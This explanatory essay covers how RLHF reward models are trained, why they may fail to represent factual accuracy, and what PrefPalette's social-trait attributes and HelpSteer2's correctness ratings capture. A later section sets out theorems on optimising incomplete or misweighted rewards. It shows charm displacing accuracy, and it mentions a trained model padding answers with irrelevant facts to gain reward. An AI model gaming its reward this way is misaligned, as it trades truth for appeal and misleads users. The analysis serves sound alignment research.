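# Which dimensions of human preference reward models can and cannot represent

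## What a reward model learns, and what it means to represent accuracy

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score for how much people would prefer that answer. It learns from preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a human rater's judgment of which is better. The technique is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert traces to philosophy, economics and optimal control in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used it with short clips of behaviour instead of written answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, applied it to a general-purpose assistant.

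Developers train a language model to maximise the score, and they also use the score to choose which version of a model to keep. Training and selection therefore don't favour a quality that the score misses, however much users care about it.

Accuracy here means both factual accuracy (the claims are true) and technical correctness (the code, proof or procedure works). It usually competes with style, which is everything about an answer that can change while its claims stay the same, such as length, formatting, tone and confidence. In *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, as when comparing two poems. Historians, physicians and programmers mostly ask questions that have right answers, but they also care how an answer reads, so a single choice between two answers has to reflect their judgments of both accuracy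 and style.

### From preference pairs to a score

The InstructGPT team hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The team then took a fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into predictions of the next word, and trained the rest to output a single number.

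The link between that number and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then

P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. If A scores 1 higher than B, σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will pick A about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

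Training runs this formula in reverse: the choices are known and the scores are not. For each pair the procedure computes both scores, subtracts the loser's from the winner's, and applies the loss

loss = −log σ(s(winner) − s(loser)).

If the model already scores the winner 1 higher than the loser, the loss is about 0.31. If it scores the winner 1 lower, the loss is about 1.31. Each training step changes the model's parameters to raise the winner's score relative to the loser's. The strength of this push equals the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Over many thousands of pairs, features of text that tend to go with winning come to raise the score.

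The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to both changes nothing, so scores have no natural zero, as Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence*. The InstructGPT team had to choose one, and set it so that answers written by its own contractors averaged 0. If both answers in a pair are false, training still raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, so a high score doesn't guarantee that an answer is true.

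*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that, given plenty of data, minimising the loss brings the predicted preference probabilities as close to those in the data as the model's form allows, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often each pair occurs. If some set of scores can reproduce the raters' choice probabilities exactly, training recovers those probabilities; otherwise it finds the nearest approximation. In both cases, training fits the model to the raters' choices on the pairs they saw, so the truth of a response affects what the model learns only to the extent that it influenced those choices.

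### One number, many reasons

A rater may prefer an answer because it is right, because it is kind, or because the other one was long, but the preference label is the same in each case. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains this using an ideal score, which is a sum of an answer's qualities, each multiplied by its true weight. The preference pairs don't specify the qualities or the weights, so training has to infer both from patterns across many examples.

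A toy case shows how serious this problem can be. Let accuracy and warmth each be either 0 or 1, and let the score be a weighted sum of the two. Suppose that every training pair compares an accurate, warm answer with an inaccurate, cold one, and that raters choose the first 73% of the time. The data then establish only that the weights add up to 1, so a model that puts full weight on accuracy, one that puts full weight on warmth, and one that splits the weight evenly all fit perfectly. But they make different predictions when an accurate, cold answer is compared with an inaccurate, warm one. The first model predicts that the accurate answer wins 73% of the time, the second 27%, and the third 50%.

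Zhao gives a medical example in which raters prefer a cautious answer that admits uncertainty to a shorter one that leaves out a critical caveat. We can't tell from this choice how much they valued caution or brevity, or which of two longer answers they would pick. The score records the outcome of a trade-off between qualities but not the reasons for it.

### Direct and attribute-based reward models

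A direct reward model, such as InstructGPT's, reads the text and outputs a score without first scoring any named attributes. Some designers try to recover the reasons behind a preference by using an attribute-based reward model, which scores the answer on several attributes, such as politeness, length or correctness, and then combines those scores into one.

Reward models can combine different qualities in several ways. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends separate outputs for helpfulness, safety and accuracy to avoid what it calls "scalar collapse", where all qualities are reduced to one number. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the weights with the conversation. A generator writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, for each dialogue. In training, it is rewarded for rubrics that score the answer people preferred higher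 and give the most weight to the main kind of support in that answer. PrefPalette, a preference model for online communities, uses a fixed list of traits such as politeness and humour.

An attribute-based model has the advantage that designers can read its weights and argue about them, but it gives the same score to any two answers with the same value on every attribute. If the attributes are politeness, humour and empathy, a false sentence that is as polite, funny and empathetic as a true one gets the same score, unless the scorers for those traits happen to pick up some trace of accuracy. A direct model doesn't have this limitation, so accuracy can affect its score, depending on the data and the network.

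### Four conditions for representing a quality

Here, a reward model represents a quality if a difference in that quality between two answers moves the score in the right direction and by enough to matter. This requires four conditions to hold.

1. Detection: the model can tell from the text which answer has more of the quality.
2. Contrast: the training pairs differ in the quality.
3. Labels: the raters' choices respond to the difference.
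4. Weight: the final score gives the quality enough weight against everything else.

A failure of any one of them can cause a pleasant wrong answer to score higher than a plain correct one, but the fixes differ. A stronger network may help with detection but doesn't fix careless labels, and better raters don't help when both answers in a pair are correct.

The first issue is whether a reward model can detect an error. Suppose someone asks when the Council of Constance ended. One answer says, in a graceful paragraph, that it closed in 1417, when the election of Pope Martin V healed the schism in the Church. The other says only "1418", which is correct, because the council continued until the spring after the election. A reward model that cannot tell which date is correct can judge the answers only by their prose, which favours the wrong one.

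Language models carry some usable information about truth. *Not One Belief* (2026) reviews studies in which simple classifiers, trained on a model's internal activations, separated true statements from false ones. One of those studies, by Orgad and colleagues, found that the signal generalises poorly from one dataset to another, so a reward model trained on general chat may not detect errors in medieval history. Judging accuracy is hard even with the evidence available. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked several language models, including GPT-5, whether summaries were attributable to the articles they summarised. The models' verdicts correlated with human judgments at 0.50 at best, against 0.59 for an older model trained specifically for that task. Gehrmann allows that quirks in the human annotations may explain part of the gap, and newer models may have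 closed it. Still, these models were given the source article, which a reward model scoring an answer about Constance usually lacks.

Whether training pairs contrast in accuracy depends on which pairs the designers collect. Suppose a programmer asks how to remove duplicates from a Python list while keeping the order. A friendly, well-explained answer proposes `list(set(items))`, which removes the duplicates but does not preserve the order. A bare one-liner, `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`, does both. Suppose also that the network can detect which answer works, but that both answers worked in every training pair and raters chose between them on clarity. Training then never rewarded the network for using that ability, so it scores the friendly answer higher because it is clearer.

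The opposite mistake is to make the losing answers too bad. Zhao warns that if every rejected answer is obviously poor, the reward model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusal but not subtle truthfulness. Accuracy also needs to vary separately from style. In the toy case above, accuracy varied in every pair but always together with warmth, so the data could not separate the two. To separate them, the data needs pairs in which the answers differ in accuracy but match in style, or in which the more accurate answer has the less appealing style. Where answers are easy to check, designers can build such pairs. Lambert, for example, describes mathematical data in which a correct solution is automatically preferred to an incorrect one.

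The labels condition concerns the raters. Suppose a patient on simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, asks about grapefruit juice. One answer says, reassuringly, that a glass at breakfast is fine because the tablet is taken at bedtime. The other says, "Avoid it. Spacing them out does not help." The second is right, because the juice affects the enzyme that breaks down the drug for more than a day. A pharmacist would see the error at once, but a rater without that training sees two confident claims, one of them in a kinder tone. There is also evidence that raters under-weight factual errors even when they could find them.

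*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a way to calculate how much inattention and bias distort raters' choices. In its model, the log odds that a rater chooses one answer over another equal β × Δ + η, where Δ is the difference in quality the rater would see after full deliberation, β is the attention the rater actually gives to that difference, and η is a pull from surface features or habit. In an invented example where the correct answer is better by Δ = 3, raters with full attention (β = 1) and no pull (η = 0) choose it 95% of the time. If attention falls to β = 0.1, they choose it 57% of the time. If there is also a pull of 0.8 towards a warmer but incorrect answer (η = −0.8), they choose the correct one 38% of the time, so most labels favour the incorrect answer.

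The middle figure is perhaps the more troubling one, because a pair can split raters evenly either when the two answers are close in value or when the difference is large but hidden. Bradley-Terry training treats both as a small gap in score. More labels can help reveal a hidden difference, but on Xing's analysis the number needed grows with the inverse square of attention, so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times the labels. More labels do not correct the pull η when it is a steady liking for, say, a familiar format, because the fitted score includes that liking.

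Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and raters compare each pair 100 times. They pick A over B 52 times and A over C 57 times, because A's merits are hard to see. They pick B over C 88 times, because that difference is obvious. B wins 136 comparisons in total and A wins 109, so a Bradley-Terry model fit to these results ranks B above A. These numbers are invented, but Xing constructs a case of the same form.

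Agreement among raters doesn't protect against any of this, since people who miss the same error agree with one another. The instructions raters receive also affect their labels. The InstructGPT team told its raters to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". The reward model was therefore trained on labels that reflected somewhat different priorities from the team's own.

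A quality that passes the other three tests can still be given too little weight. Suppose a student asks what a p-value of 0.03 means. A pleasant answer congratulates the student and explains, wrongly, that there is only a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true. A plain answer correctly explains that if the null hypothesis were true, data at least this extreme would turn up 3% of the time. Suppose also that a reward model detects the error and gives the plain answer 0.8 for being right, but gives the pleasant one 1.2 for warmth and readability. The wrong answer then scores 0.4 higher, which means the model predicts that raters will prefer it 60% of the time. Accuracy has enough weight only if the advantage for being right exceeds the advantage in style that a wrong answer is likely to have. That advantage in style may grow once a language model trains against the score and learns to write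 more pleasing answers.

Designers can also give a dimension too little weight. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined FactGRPO, a training method whose reward depends on how many of an answer's claims a checker can support. The reward includes a term for relevance, but its weight is so small that an irrelevant true claim earns as much as a relevant one. A model can therefore raise its reward by padding a biography with true but irrelevant facts.

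In a direct reward model the weights are implicit, and a designer can learn them only by testing. InstructGPT's raters marked made-up content in a separate yes-or-no field, but the loss has no term for that field, so made-up content could lower a score only if it had changed how raters ranked the answers. An attribute-based model lets its designers set or inspect the weights, but only for the attributes on its list. If accuracy isn't listed, it has no weight of its own, even if the raters were well informed and chose carefully.

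## Choosing attributes: what a fixed list of social traits leaves out

Designers of an attribute-based reward model must choose which qualities of an answer it measures. Some take their list from psychology or from research on how people communicate, before examining any preference data. PrefPalette is a useful case because its list is long, its test communities include one for historians, and its published results allow a fairly exact estimate of how much the list contributed.

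In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which of two comments an online community would prefer, and to show which traits drove the preference. Their data come from 680 subreddits, communities on the discussion site Reddit whose members vote comments up or down. The comment with the higher score, upvotes minus downvotes, counts as the preferred one. The team picked 45 subreddits at random for evaluation, including r/AskHistorians, where people ask historians questions and moderators enforce strict standards for answers.

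### The nineteen attributes

Nine of PrefPalette's attributes describe how people communicate: formality, verbosity, directness, assertiveness, supportiveness, politeness, sarcasm, humour and empathy. The other ten are motives that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed as basic and common to all cultures: self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and excitement), hedonism (pleasure), achievement (success), power (status and control), security (safety and stability), conformity (self-restraint and obedience to rules), tradition (respect for custom), benevolence (care for people close to you) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

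None of the 19 attributes concerns whether a comment is true. If you swapped the dates in the two answers about the Council of Constance, so that the graceful paragraph was right and the bare answer wrong, none of the 19 values would change. A designer can try this swap on any list of attributes before collecting preference pairs, to see whether any value changes.

PrefPalette grew out of an earlier project by an overlapping team. In *ValueScope*, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) studied 13 subreddits using six traits: politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour, formality and verbosity. To choose the traits, they had GPT-4 sort the top 5,000 subreddits into 30 topics, identified the most prominent norms in each topic, and asked people who knew the communities which norms mattered most. They suggested optimism, empathy and confidence as further traits.

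A fixed list of traits affects how researchers interpret a community, as well as what a model can score. In the politics subreddits, Park and colleagues found that approval falls steeply as comments become more casual. They note that this fits the communities' rules, including "no disinformation". That rule is about truth, but the closest of the six traits is formality. They also found that r/askscience favours serious and supportive comments, and that its parody, r/shittyaskscience, places less value on support. These findings describe the tone r/askscience prefers, but not whether it prefers accurate comments.

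*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) similarly tests reward models on four value orientations and four features of style (verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth), using 165,888 comparisons. Off-the-shelf models tended to favour verbose and confident answers. When one answer matched a user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, the models tended to favour the one that matched the style. The paper calls this a "style-over-substance" bias, but "substance" here means agreement with the user's values, so the result doesn't show how the models treat false claims.

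### Rewriting comments to isolate one trait

Polite comments may also be longer than rude ones or come from calmer discussions, so a designer can't measure politeness just by comparing the two. Li and colleagues therefore created different versions of the same comment to compare. For each attribute, they took 100 comments from each of the 680 subreddits and had Llama 3 405B, a large language model from Meta, rewrite every comment at five levels of that attribute, which gave 340,000 rewrites. The five versions of a comment form ten pairs, so each attribute has 680,000 pairs in which one version has more of the trait than the other.

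Write y for the original comment and y(a, l) for its rewrite at level l of attribute a. The rewrite should satisfy three conditions:

- s(y(a, l)) ≈ s(y), where s stands for the content of the comment apart from its attributes;
- A_a(y(a, l)) ≈ l, where A_a is the intensity of attribute a;
- A_k(y(a, l)) ≈ A_k(y) for every other attribute k.

So a politeness rewrite should change how polite the comment is and leave its content, its humour and everything else alone.

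The team then trained a separate small model for each attribute, starting from a version of Llama 3 with about a billion parameters. These attribute predictors are trained with the same Bradley-Terry loss as a reward model, but they learn to predict which of two texts has more of the attribute instead of which one people preferred.

Under the condition on content, two rewrites of a comment make the same claims, so they are both true or both false. Suppose a politeness predictor's score is p + c × v, where p measures politeness, v is 1 for a true comment and 0 for a false one, and c is the weight the predictor happens to give to truth. The two rewrites have the same v, so their scores differ only in p. The loss depends on that difference, so it is the same for any c, and training gives no signal to raise or lower c. This holds for all 680,000 pairs because the dataset's design rules out contrast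 in accuracy, and contrast is one of the four conditions for representing a quality.

The predictors may still contain information about truth, since each started as a general language model and may retain some of what that model learned. But nothing in their training rewards retaining it.

On rewrites held out from training, the predictors picked the version with more of the trait between 98.4% and 100% of the time. The same large model wrote the training and test versions, so these figures show that the predictors learned each trait as that model expresses it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly validate the attributes with human annotations. A predictor could also score 100% without any ability to detect whether a text is true, because the test pairs, like the training pairs, hold content constant.

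In practice, the rewrites don't hold content constant. Li and colleagues print one comment about a medical symptom at five levels of supportiveness. In the least supportive version, the writer complains that nobody talks about this "super obvious symptom". The neutral version says that the symptom is common and "not often discussed". The most supportive says that it is "way more common than people think" and can be very hard to live with. The neutral and most supportive versions make a claim about how common the symptom is, but the least supportive doesn't. The fourth version opens with "same lol", which suggests that the writer has the symptom too.

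These shifts accidentally make the training pairs differ in truth as well. If the symptom is in fact rare, the most supportive version contains a false statement that the least supportive one lacks, and the loss trains the predictor to score the false version higher. If the symptom is common, the loss favours a version with an extra true statement. The label comes from supportiveness in both cases, so the predictor learns nothing reliable about truth. It may learn that telling people their problem is widespread is supportive, whether or not it is true.

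One printed example can't show how often this happens. ValueScope gives a rough idea. Park and colleagues used the same kind of rewriting with a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, and checked the results. Their automatic filters, one of which tested whether the content had survived, removed 33% of the rewrites. Annotators who knew the communities then compared 195 of the remaining rewrites with their originals and judged the content at least "roughly similar" in 86% of cases. Even a roughly similar rewrite can get a date or a dose wrong. A larger model probably does better, but Li and colleagues report no comparable filter or check.

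Some attributes make the condition hard to meet. To rewrite "It ended in 1418" at the highest level of verbosity, a model has to fill a paragraph. If it adds the election of the pope or the reasons for the delay, it adds claims that could each be wrong.

Li and colleagues say their method works with any set of attributes, but its rewriting step can't add correctness as a twentieth. Making a comment more correct means changing its claims, which breaks the condition that content stays the same. The rewriting model would also have to know which claims are true. Designers who want correctness on the list need to measure it another way, such as by having people rate it directly.

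### From traits to a predicted vote

The vote predictor is another Llama model with about a billion parameters. It encodes the post and the comment as a long list of numbers, h_text. Each of the 19 attribute predictors also reads the comment and supplies its own internal encoding, h_1 to h_19. These 19 encodings contain more information than the single score each predictor gives for an attribute such as politeness or humor.

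A small network then compares each attribute's encoding with the text encoding and computes a relevance value e_i for attribute i. The model converts these values into attention weights:

α_i = exp(e_i) / (exp(e_1) + … + exp(e_19)).

The weights are positive and add up to 1. They can differ from comment to comment, so humour can count for more under a joke than under a question about grief. The model combines everything as

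h = h_text + γ × (α_1 h_1 + … + α_19 h_19),

where γ, which training adjusts from a starting value of 0.5, sets how much the attributes contribute. A final layer turns h into a score, which the team trains on the votes with the same loss.

Running 19 extra models for every comment takes a lot of compute, so Li and colleagues gradually remove the attribute signals during training. At each step they drop the attributes with some probability, leaving the model with only h_text. That probability rises steadily, reaching 0.4 at step 30,000 and 0.8 at step 60,000, then stays at 0.8 for the rest of the 100,000 steps. They want the text encoding to capture whatever the attributes contributed, so that the finished model can run without the attribute predictors.

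This design can still capture accuracy through the text encoding, h_text, which is trained directly on the votes and isn't limited to a fixed list of traits. If members of r/AskHistorians regularly vote correct dates above incorrect ones, and the network can sometimes recognise an incorrect date, training will push h_text to register the error, just as it would in a direct reward model. Once the designers remove the attribute predictors, only the text encoding remains, so the finished PrefPalette is in effect a direct reward model that was trained with the help of 19 social traits.

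Accuracy can take this route only under the conditions from the previous section. The network has to detect the error, and a model with a billion parameters has learned few dates in medieval history. The votes also have to reflect the error, but they depend too on when a comment appeared and how many people saw it. Li and colleagues acknowledge the gap in their list when discussing their model's mistakes, writing that preferences also depend on qualities beyond the 19, "such as technical accuracy or factual correctness".

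The attention weights are also limited as explanations because they must add up to 1. With 19 attributes, the average weight is about 5%, and a high weight means only that an attribute mattered more than the others on the list. If members of a community cared most about accuracy, which is not on the list, the weights could not show it, because they would still add up to 1 and some other trait would rank first.

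### Reading the results

Li and colleagues compare PrefPalette with several alternatives. One is GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, which they asked to pick the preferred comment. Another is a plain reward model with about a billion parameters, trained on posts, comments and votes, which they call Dialog-RPT after an earlier Reddit model. Their ValueScope baseline is this plain model plus information about when people posted, so it doesn't use ValueScope's six traits. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model predicted correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

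| Test data | GPT-4o | Dialog-RPT | ValueScope | PrefPalette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/AskHistorians | 66.8 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 91.6 |
| r/explainlikeimfive | 62.4 | 76.3 | 79.6 | 80.2 |
| r/NoStupidQuestions | 61.3 | 63.2 | 68.7 | 69.4 |
| r/AskOuija | 53.4 | 89.0 | 90.3 | 90.6 |
| Average of 45 communities | 57.9 | 80.9 | 83.7 | 84.9 |
| Later data (January 2023) | – | 56.2 | 68.0 | 69.3 |

The paper's abstract reports that PrefPalette outperforms GPT-4o by 46.6%. This is the relative gain from GPT-4o's 57.9% to PrefPalette's 84.9%, a difference of 27 percentage points. GPT-4o had no training on these communities' votes. A plain reward model with that training but no attributes already scores 80.9%, so most of the difference has nothing to do with attributes.

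A better way to measure what the attributes add is to compare PrefPalette with a version that lacks them, which averages 83.7%. The 19 attributes raise accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, eliminating about 7% of the remaining errors. This improvement is larger than the variation between training runs. But at least on Reddit votes, a model can predict almost as well without the list, because it takes the text itself as input.

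It isn't clear that the traits themselves produce even this gain. Li and colleagues also tested a version that receives each attribute's score as a number next to the comment. It averaged 84.0%, only 0.3 points above the model with no attributes. The rest of the gain appears when the model receives the predictors' full encodings, weighted by attention. The team credits the weighting, which adapts to context, but 19 extra encodings of the same comment may help somewhat regardless of which traits the predictors learned to detect. The nine norms alone give 84.5% and the ten Schwartz values alone give 84.4%, so two quite different lists help by nearly the same amount. Training the predictors on scrambled labels would help separate these explanations.

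On r/AskHistorians, an expert community, PrefPalette predicts 91.6% of pairs correctly, against 89.0% for the plain model. The ValueScope baseline shows that posting times account for 1.5 of the 2.6 points between them. PrefPalette does nearly as well, at 90.6%, on r/AskOuija, where members spell out joke answers one letter at a time as if on a Ouija board. A high share of correct predictions shows that a community's votes follow a pattern the model can find. On r/AskHistorians that pattern may be something other than historical accuracy, so the result doesn't establish that the model has learned what historians value.

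The attention weights are inconclusive. For r/AskHistorians, they are highest on verbosity and stimulation, and Li and colleagues take the weight on verbosity to reflect the community's standards for thorough, well-researched answers. To check, they measured the correlation between comment length and votes there and found it was 0.12, which means length accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in votes. If both quantities followed a bell curve, someone who always picked the longer of two comments would pick the one with more votes about 54% of the time. Votes are far more lopsided than a bell curve, so this is only a rough estimate, but it is far below 91.6%. For stimulation, human ratings of 100 pairs gave a correlation of 0.10, and with so few pairs the true value could easily be zero.

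The top-ranked trait explains very little of how people vote, and most of the model's success comes from something else in the text or its context. Some of that could be accuracy. Careful historians tend to write long answers, so some of the effect attributed to verbosity may come from the research behind the answer. We can't separate length from accuracy with these results because no test pairs vary accuracy while holding length fixed.

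The published examples are another reason to be cautious about treating the weights as explanations of a preference. For each of three communities, Li and colleagues show one comment pair that PrefPalette predicted correctly and one that it got wrong. The top attributes and their values are identical for both pairs. In one of the failures, someone on r/blackmirror asks for news about when the next season is coming. Members preferred a reply saying that new episodes were confirmed, but PrefPalette ranked a reply saying that the last episode was "sooo good" higher. ValueScope predicted this pair correctly. One pair proves little, but a model that has learned to favor enthusiasm could be expected to make this kind of error.

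The models were trained on data from 2022. On comments from January 2023, PrefPalette's accuracy falls to 69.3% (last row of the table), and it loses nearly half of its advantage over guessing. Standards for a good historical answer don't change that much in a month, so much of what the models learned was probably tied to the topics and habits of 2022. Li and colleagues report this result only as an average, so the drop may be smaller on r/AskHistorians.

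### What happens when a reward leaves something out

So far an incomplete list has led only to a few wrong predictions, but it can do more harm when developers train a language model to maximise the score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) analyses this case mathematically, starting from the premise that designers put into a reward what they can measure. A company that recommends videos can easily count clicks but would struggle to measure its users' well-being.

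The model describes a state of the world by how much it contains of each of L attributes that people value. The state's value, U, rises with each attribute. Resources are limited, so a constraint C, which also rises with each attribute, determines which states are possible. At the limit, increasing one attribute requires reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum level. The designers write a reward that depends on fewer than L of the attributes and rises with each one it includes. A machine then changes the world step by step until the reward is as high as possible.

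The first result is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward includes, and get a higher reward. The process would therefore not have settled.

In an example adapted from one that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use for recommendations, a community values politeness, humour, accuracy and good sources in an answer. The answer's total value is the sum of these four amounts. None can be negative, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The reward counts only politeness and humour.

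| Stage of training | Politeness | Humour | Accuracy | Sources | Reward | Value to community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the incomplete reward helps, because the answers were dry and can become a little warmer with little loss of accuracy. From the midpoint on, the loss of accuracy outweighs each gain in charm, and the community ends up worse off than at the start. The reward rises throughout, so someone watching only the reward would see steady progress.

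In this example, the floor at zero limits the damage. The main theorem gives a condition under which the damage has no limit. For every level of value, the possible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. When this condition holds, any reward that omits an attribute will eventually bring total value down to any given level, provided that the omitted attribute's floor is low enough. Conversely, if every incomplete reward has this effect, the condition must hold.

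Two attributes are enough to show how this works. Let value be accuracy plus charm, let the reward be charm alone, and let the constraint be e^accuracy + e^charm ≤ 2. Both attributes start at 0, so the value is 0. Lowering accuracy allows more charm, but charm can never exceed 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If the floor for accuracy is −10, the machine lowers accuracy to −10 and the value ends at about −9.3. With a floor of −100, the value ends at about −99.3. Lowering accuracy from −5 to −10 adds only 0.003 to charm, but the machine does it because the reward doesn't include accuracy.

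Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. If the machine can keep every omitted attribute unchanged, a suitably chosen reward produces only gains, but this is hard to do for attributes that nobody has listed. Alternatively, people can keep revising the reward. They include the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, let the machine improve those a little, and then choose again. Each round improves value if the steps are small and the machine doesn't waste resources. In the four-attribute example, the designers would have to notice around the midpoint that accuracy was slipping and add it to the reward, which they can do only if someone is checking accuracy separately.

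### How far the theorem applies to PrefPalette

PrefPalette predicts votes, and Li and colleagues did not train a language model to maximize its score. The theorem is about the effects of such training, so it doesn't apply to the 84.9% figure. A list of attributes that omits accuracy can adequately describe what a community likes and still be a poor basis for a reward.

Even if someone used PrefPalette as a reward, the theorem would not apply directly, because it assumes a reward that depends only on the listed attributes. PrefPalette's score also depends on the text encoding, which may contain some information about accuracy. The theorem better fits a model that scores the 19 traits and adds up the results. It also assumes that more of each attribute is always better, which fits these traits badly. People don't want unlimited formality, for example, and Park and colleagues look for the level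 of each trait at which approval peaks. A designer could avoid this problem by measuring how close an answer comes to the preferred level.

The assumption about limited resources matters more in practice. In the theorem, accuracy falls because sacrificing it frees resources that can raise the reward. But an answer can often be both polite and correct without using more resources, and then training for politeness doesn't push the model to be less accurate. Politeness and accuracy do conflict when space is limited, when the honest reply is "nobody knows", or when a false reassurance sounds kinder than a true warning, as with the patient who asked about grapefruit juice. The theorem also describes training that continues until the reward can rise no further. Developers usually stop well before that and penalise the model for moving far from where it started, as the InstructGPT team did. This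 limits the damage in the same way as stopping at the midpoint of the table would.

### Why adding accuracy to the list may not be enough

Even a complete list of attributes may not solve the problem. The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2026 that the theorem considers too narrow a class of rewards, since a reward can mention everything people value and still be a simplified version of their values. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. What they call tradeoff proxies rise with every attribute that people care about but may weight the attributes differently than people do.

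Suppose a community values an answer at 2 × accuracy + charm, but the reward is accuracy + 2 × charm. Neither attribute can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best possible answer has accuracy 8.9 and charm 4.5, for a value of 22.4. Training that fully maximizes the reward produces an answer with accuracy 4.5 and charm 8.9, for a value of 17.9. If the reward counts charm a hundred times as heavily as accuracy, accuracy falls to 0.1 and the value to 10.2, even though accuracy is on the list and has a positive weight.

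Cross and colleagues prove a theorem that generalises this to cases where the possible states are bounded. The Pareto frontier is the set of states from which you cannot raise one attribute without lowering another. If the worst state on it has value 10, as in this example, then some reward that rises with every attribute will drive value down to 10 under unlimited optimisation, but no such reward is guaranteed to push it below 10. The worst case therefore depends on the available trade-offs. Badly chosen weights do little harm if the most charming answers possible are also quite accurate, but if charm can displace accuracy entirely, the amount of accuracy that remains depends on the weights.

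Under the conditions of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's earlier theorem, every reward that omits an attribute does severe damage once the floor is low enough. Cross and colleagues show only that some rewards with a complete list do damage, and they stress that their results don't establish how likely training is to produce such a reward. A complete list, unlike an incomplete one, also guarantees that the process ends on the frontier, so the machine won't give up accuracy without getting some other valued quality in return.

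Cross and colleagues also prove that a reward can agree closely with human values on all but an arbitrarily small share of possible states and still lead to the worst possible outcome under unlimited optimisation. They essentially take the true values and add a narrow spike that gives the worst state the highest reward. Tests will almost never land on the spike, but a process that searches for the highest reward will find it. They call this construction "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural rewards that pass a strict test to be well aligned with human values. Still, PrefPalette mispredicts about 15% of pairs, and the harm depends on which pairs those are. If they are mostly close calls between two jokes, the errors are harmless, but if they include the pairs where a charming answer is wrong, a language model trained on the score will learn to write such answers.

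## Adding correctness as a rated attribute

When a list of attributes leaves out accuracy, the obvious fix is to add it. Two open systems from 2024, HelpSteer2 and ArmoRM, do this with ratings. A person or a language model scores each answer on several attributes, including correctness, and the reward model learns to predict those scores. Newer models have surpassed both systems, but researchers still use their data and scores, and both teams published enough detail to check what a correctness score measures.

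### Five ratings for every answer

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that NVIDIA built from 10,681 prompts with two answers each. About 1,000 contractors in the United States, at least three per answer, rated the answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Because the raters had no programming expertise, the team removed prompts that contained code.

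The second attribute in the guidelines is "Correctness/Completeness". An answer gets a 4 if it makes no false claims and leaves out nothing necessary. A 2 can mean that it includes minor made-up details or misses some real ones, so readers can't tell from the score alone whether anything in the answer is false. Raters could tick one box for incorrect information and another if they couldn't verify the key claims, but the reward model learns only from the five scores.

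Raters can score correctness separately from helpfulness when they can see the difference. In one example from the guidelines, a user pastes a paragraph about a song and asks for a yes or no answer on whether it contains any religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 on both attributes, while a full sentence with the same meaning gets 4 for correctness but 3 for helpfulness.

The reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs five numbers. Write h for its internal encoding of the prompt and answer. The predicted rating on attribute j is

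r̂_j = v_j · h,

where training fits the list of numbers v_j by minimising the squared error (r̂_j − r_j)² against the human rating r_j. To turn the predictions into one score for training a language model, the team used

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

They chose the weights that best separated preferred from rejected answers on RewardBench, a public test of reward models.

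A large weight on correctness helps only if the model predicts correctness accurately. The two earlier explanations of a p-value illustrate this with invented ratings. The pleasant but wrong one gets 3.5 for helpfulness, 1 for correctness and 4 for coherence, for a weighted total of 4.9. The plain, correct one gets 3, 4 and 3.5, for a total of 6.7. But if the model misses the error and predicts 3.5 for the wrong explanation's correctness, that explanation's total rises to 6.9, higher than the correct one's.

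### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights work badly for some prompts. Safety should count for a lot in a question about explosives and very little in one about algebra. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2024) therefore introduces ArmoRM, which predicts 19 scores and computes new weights for each prompt.

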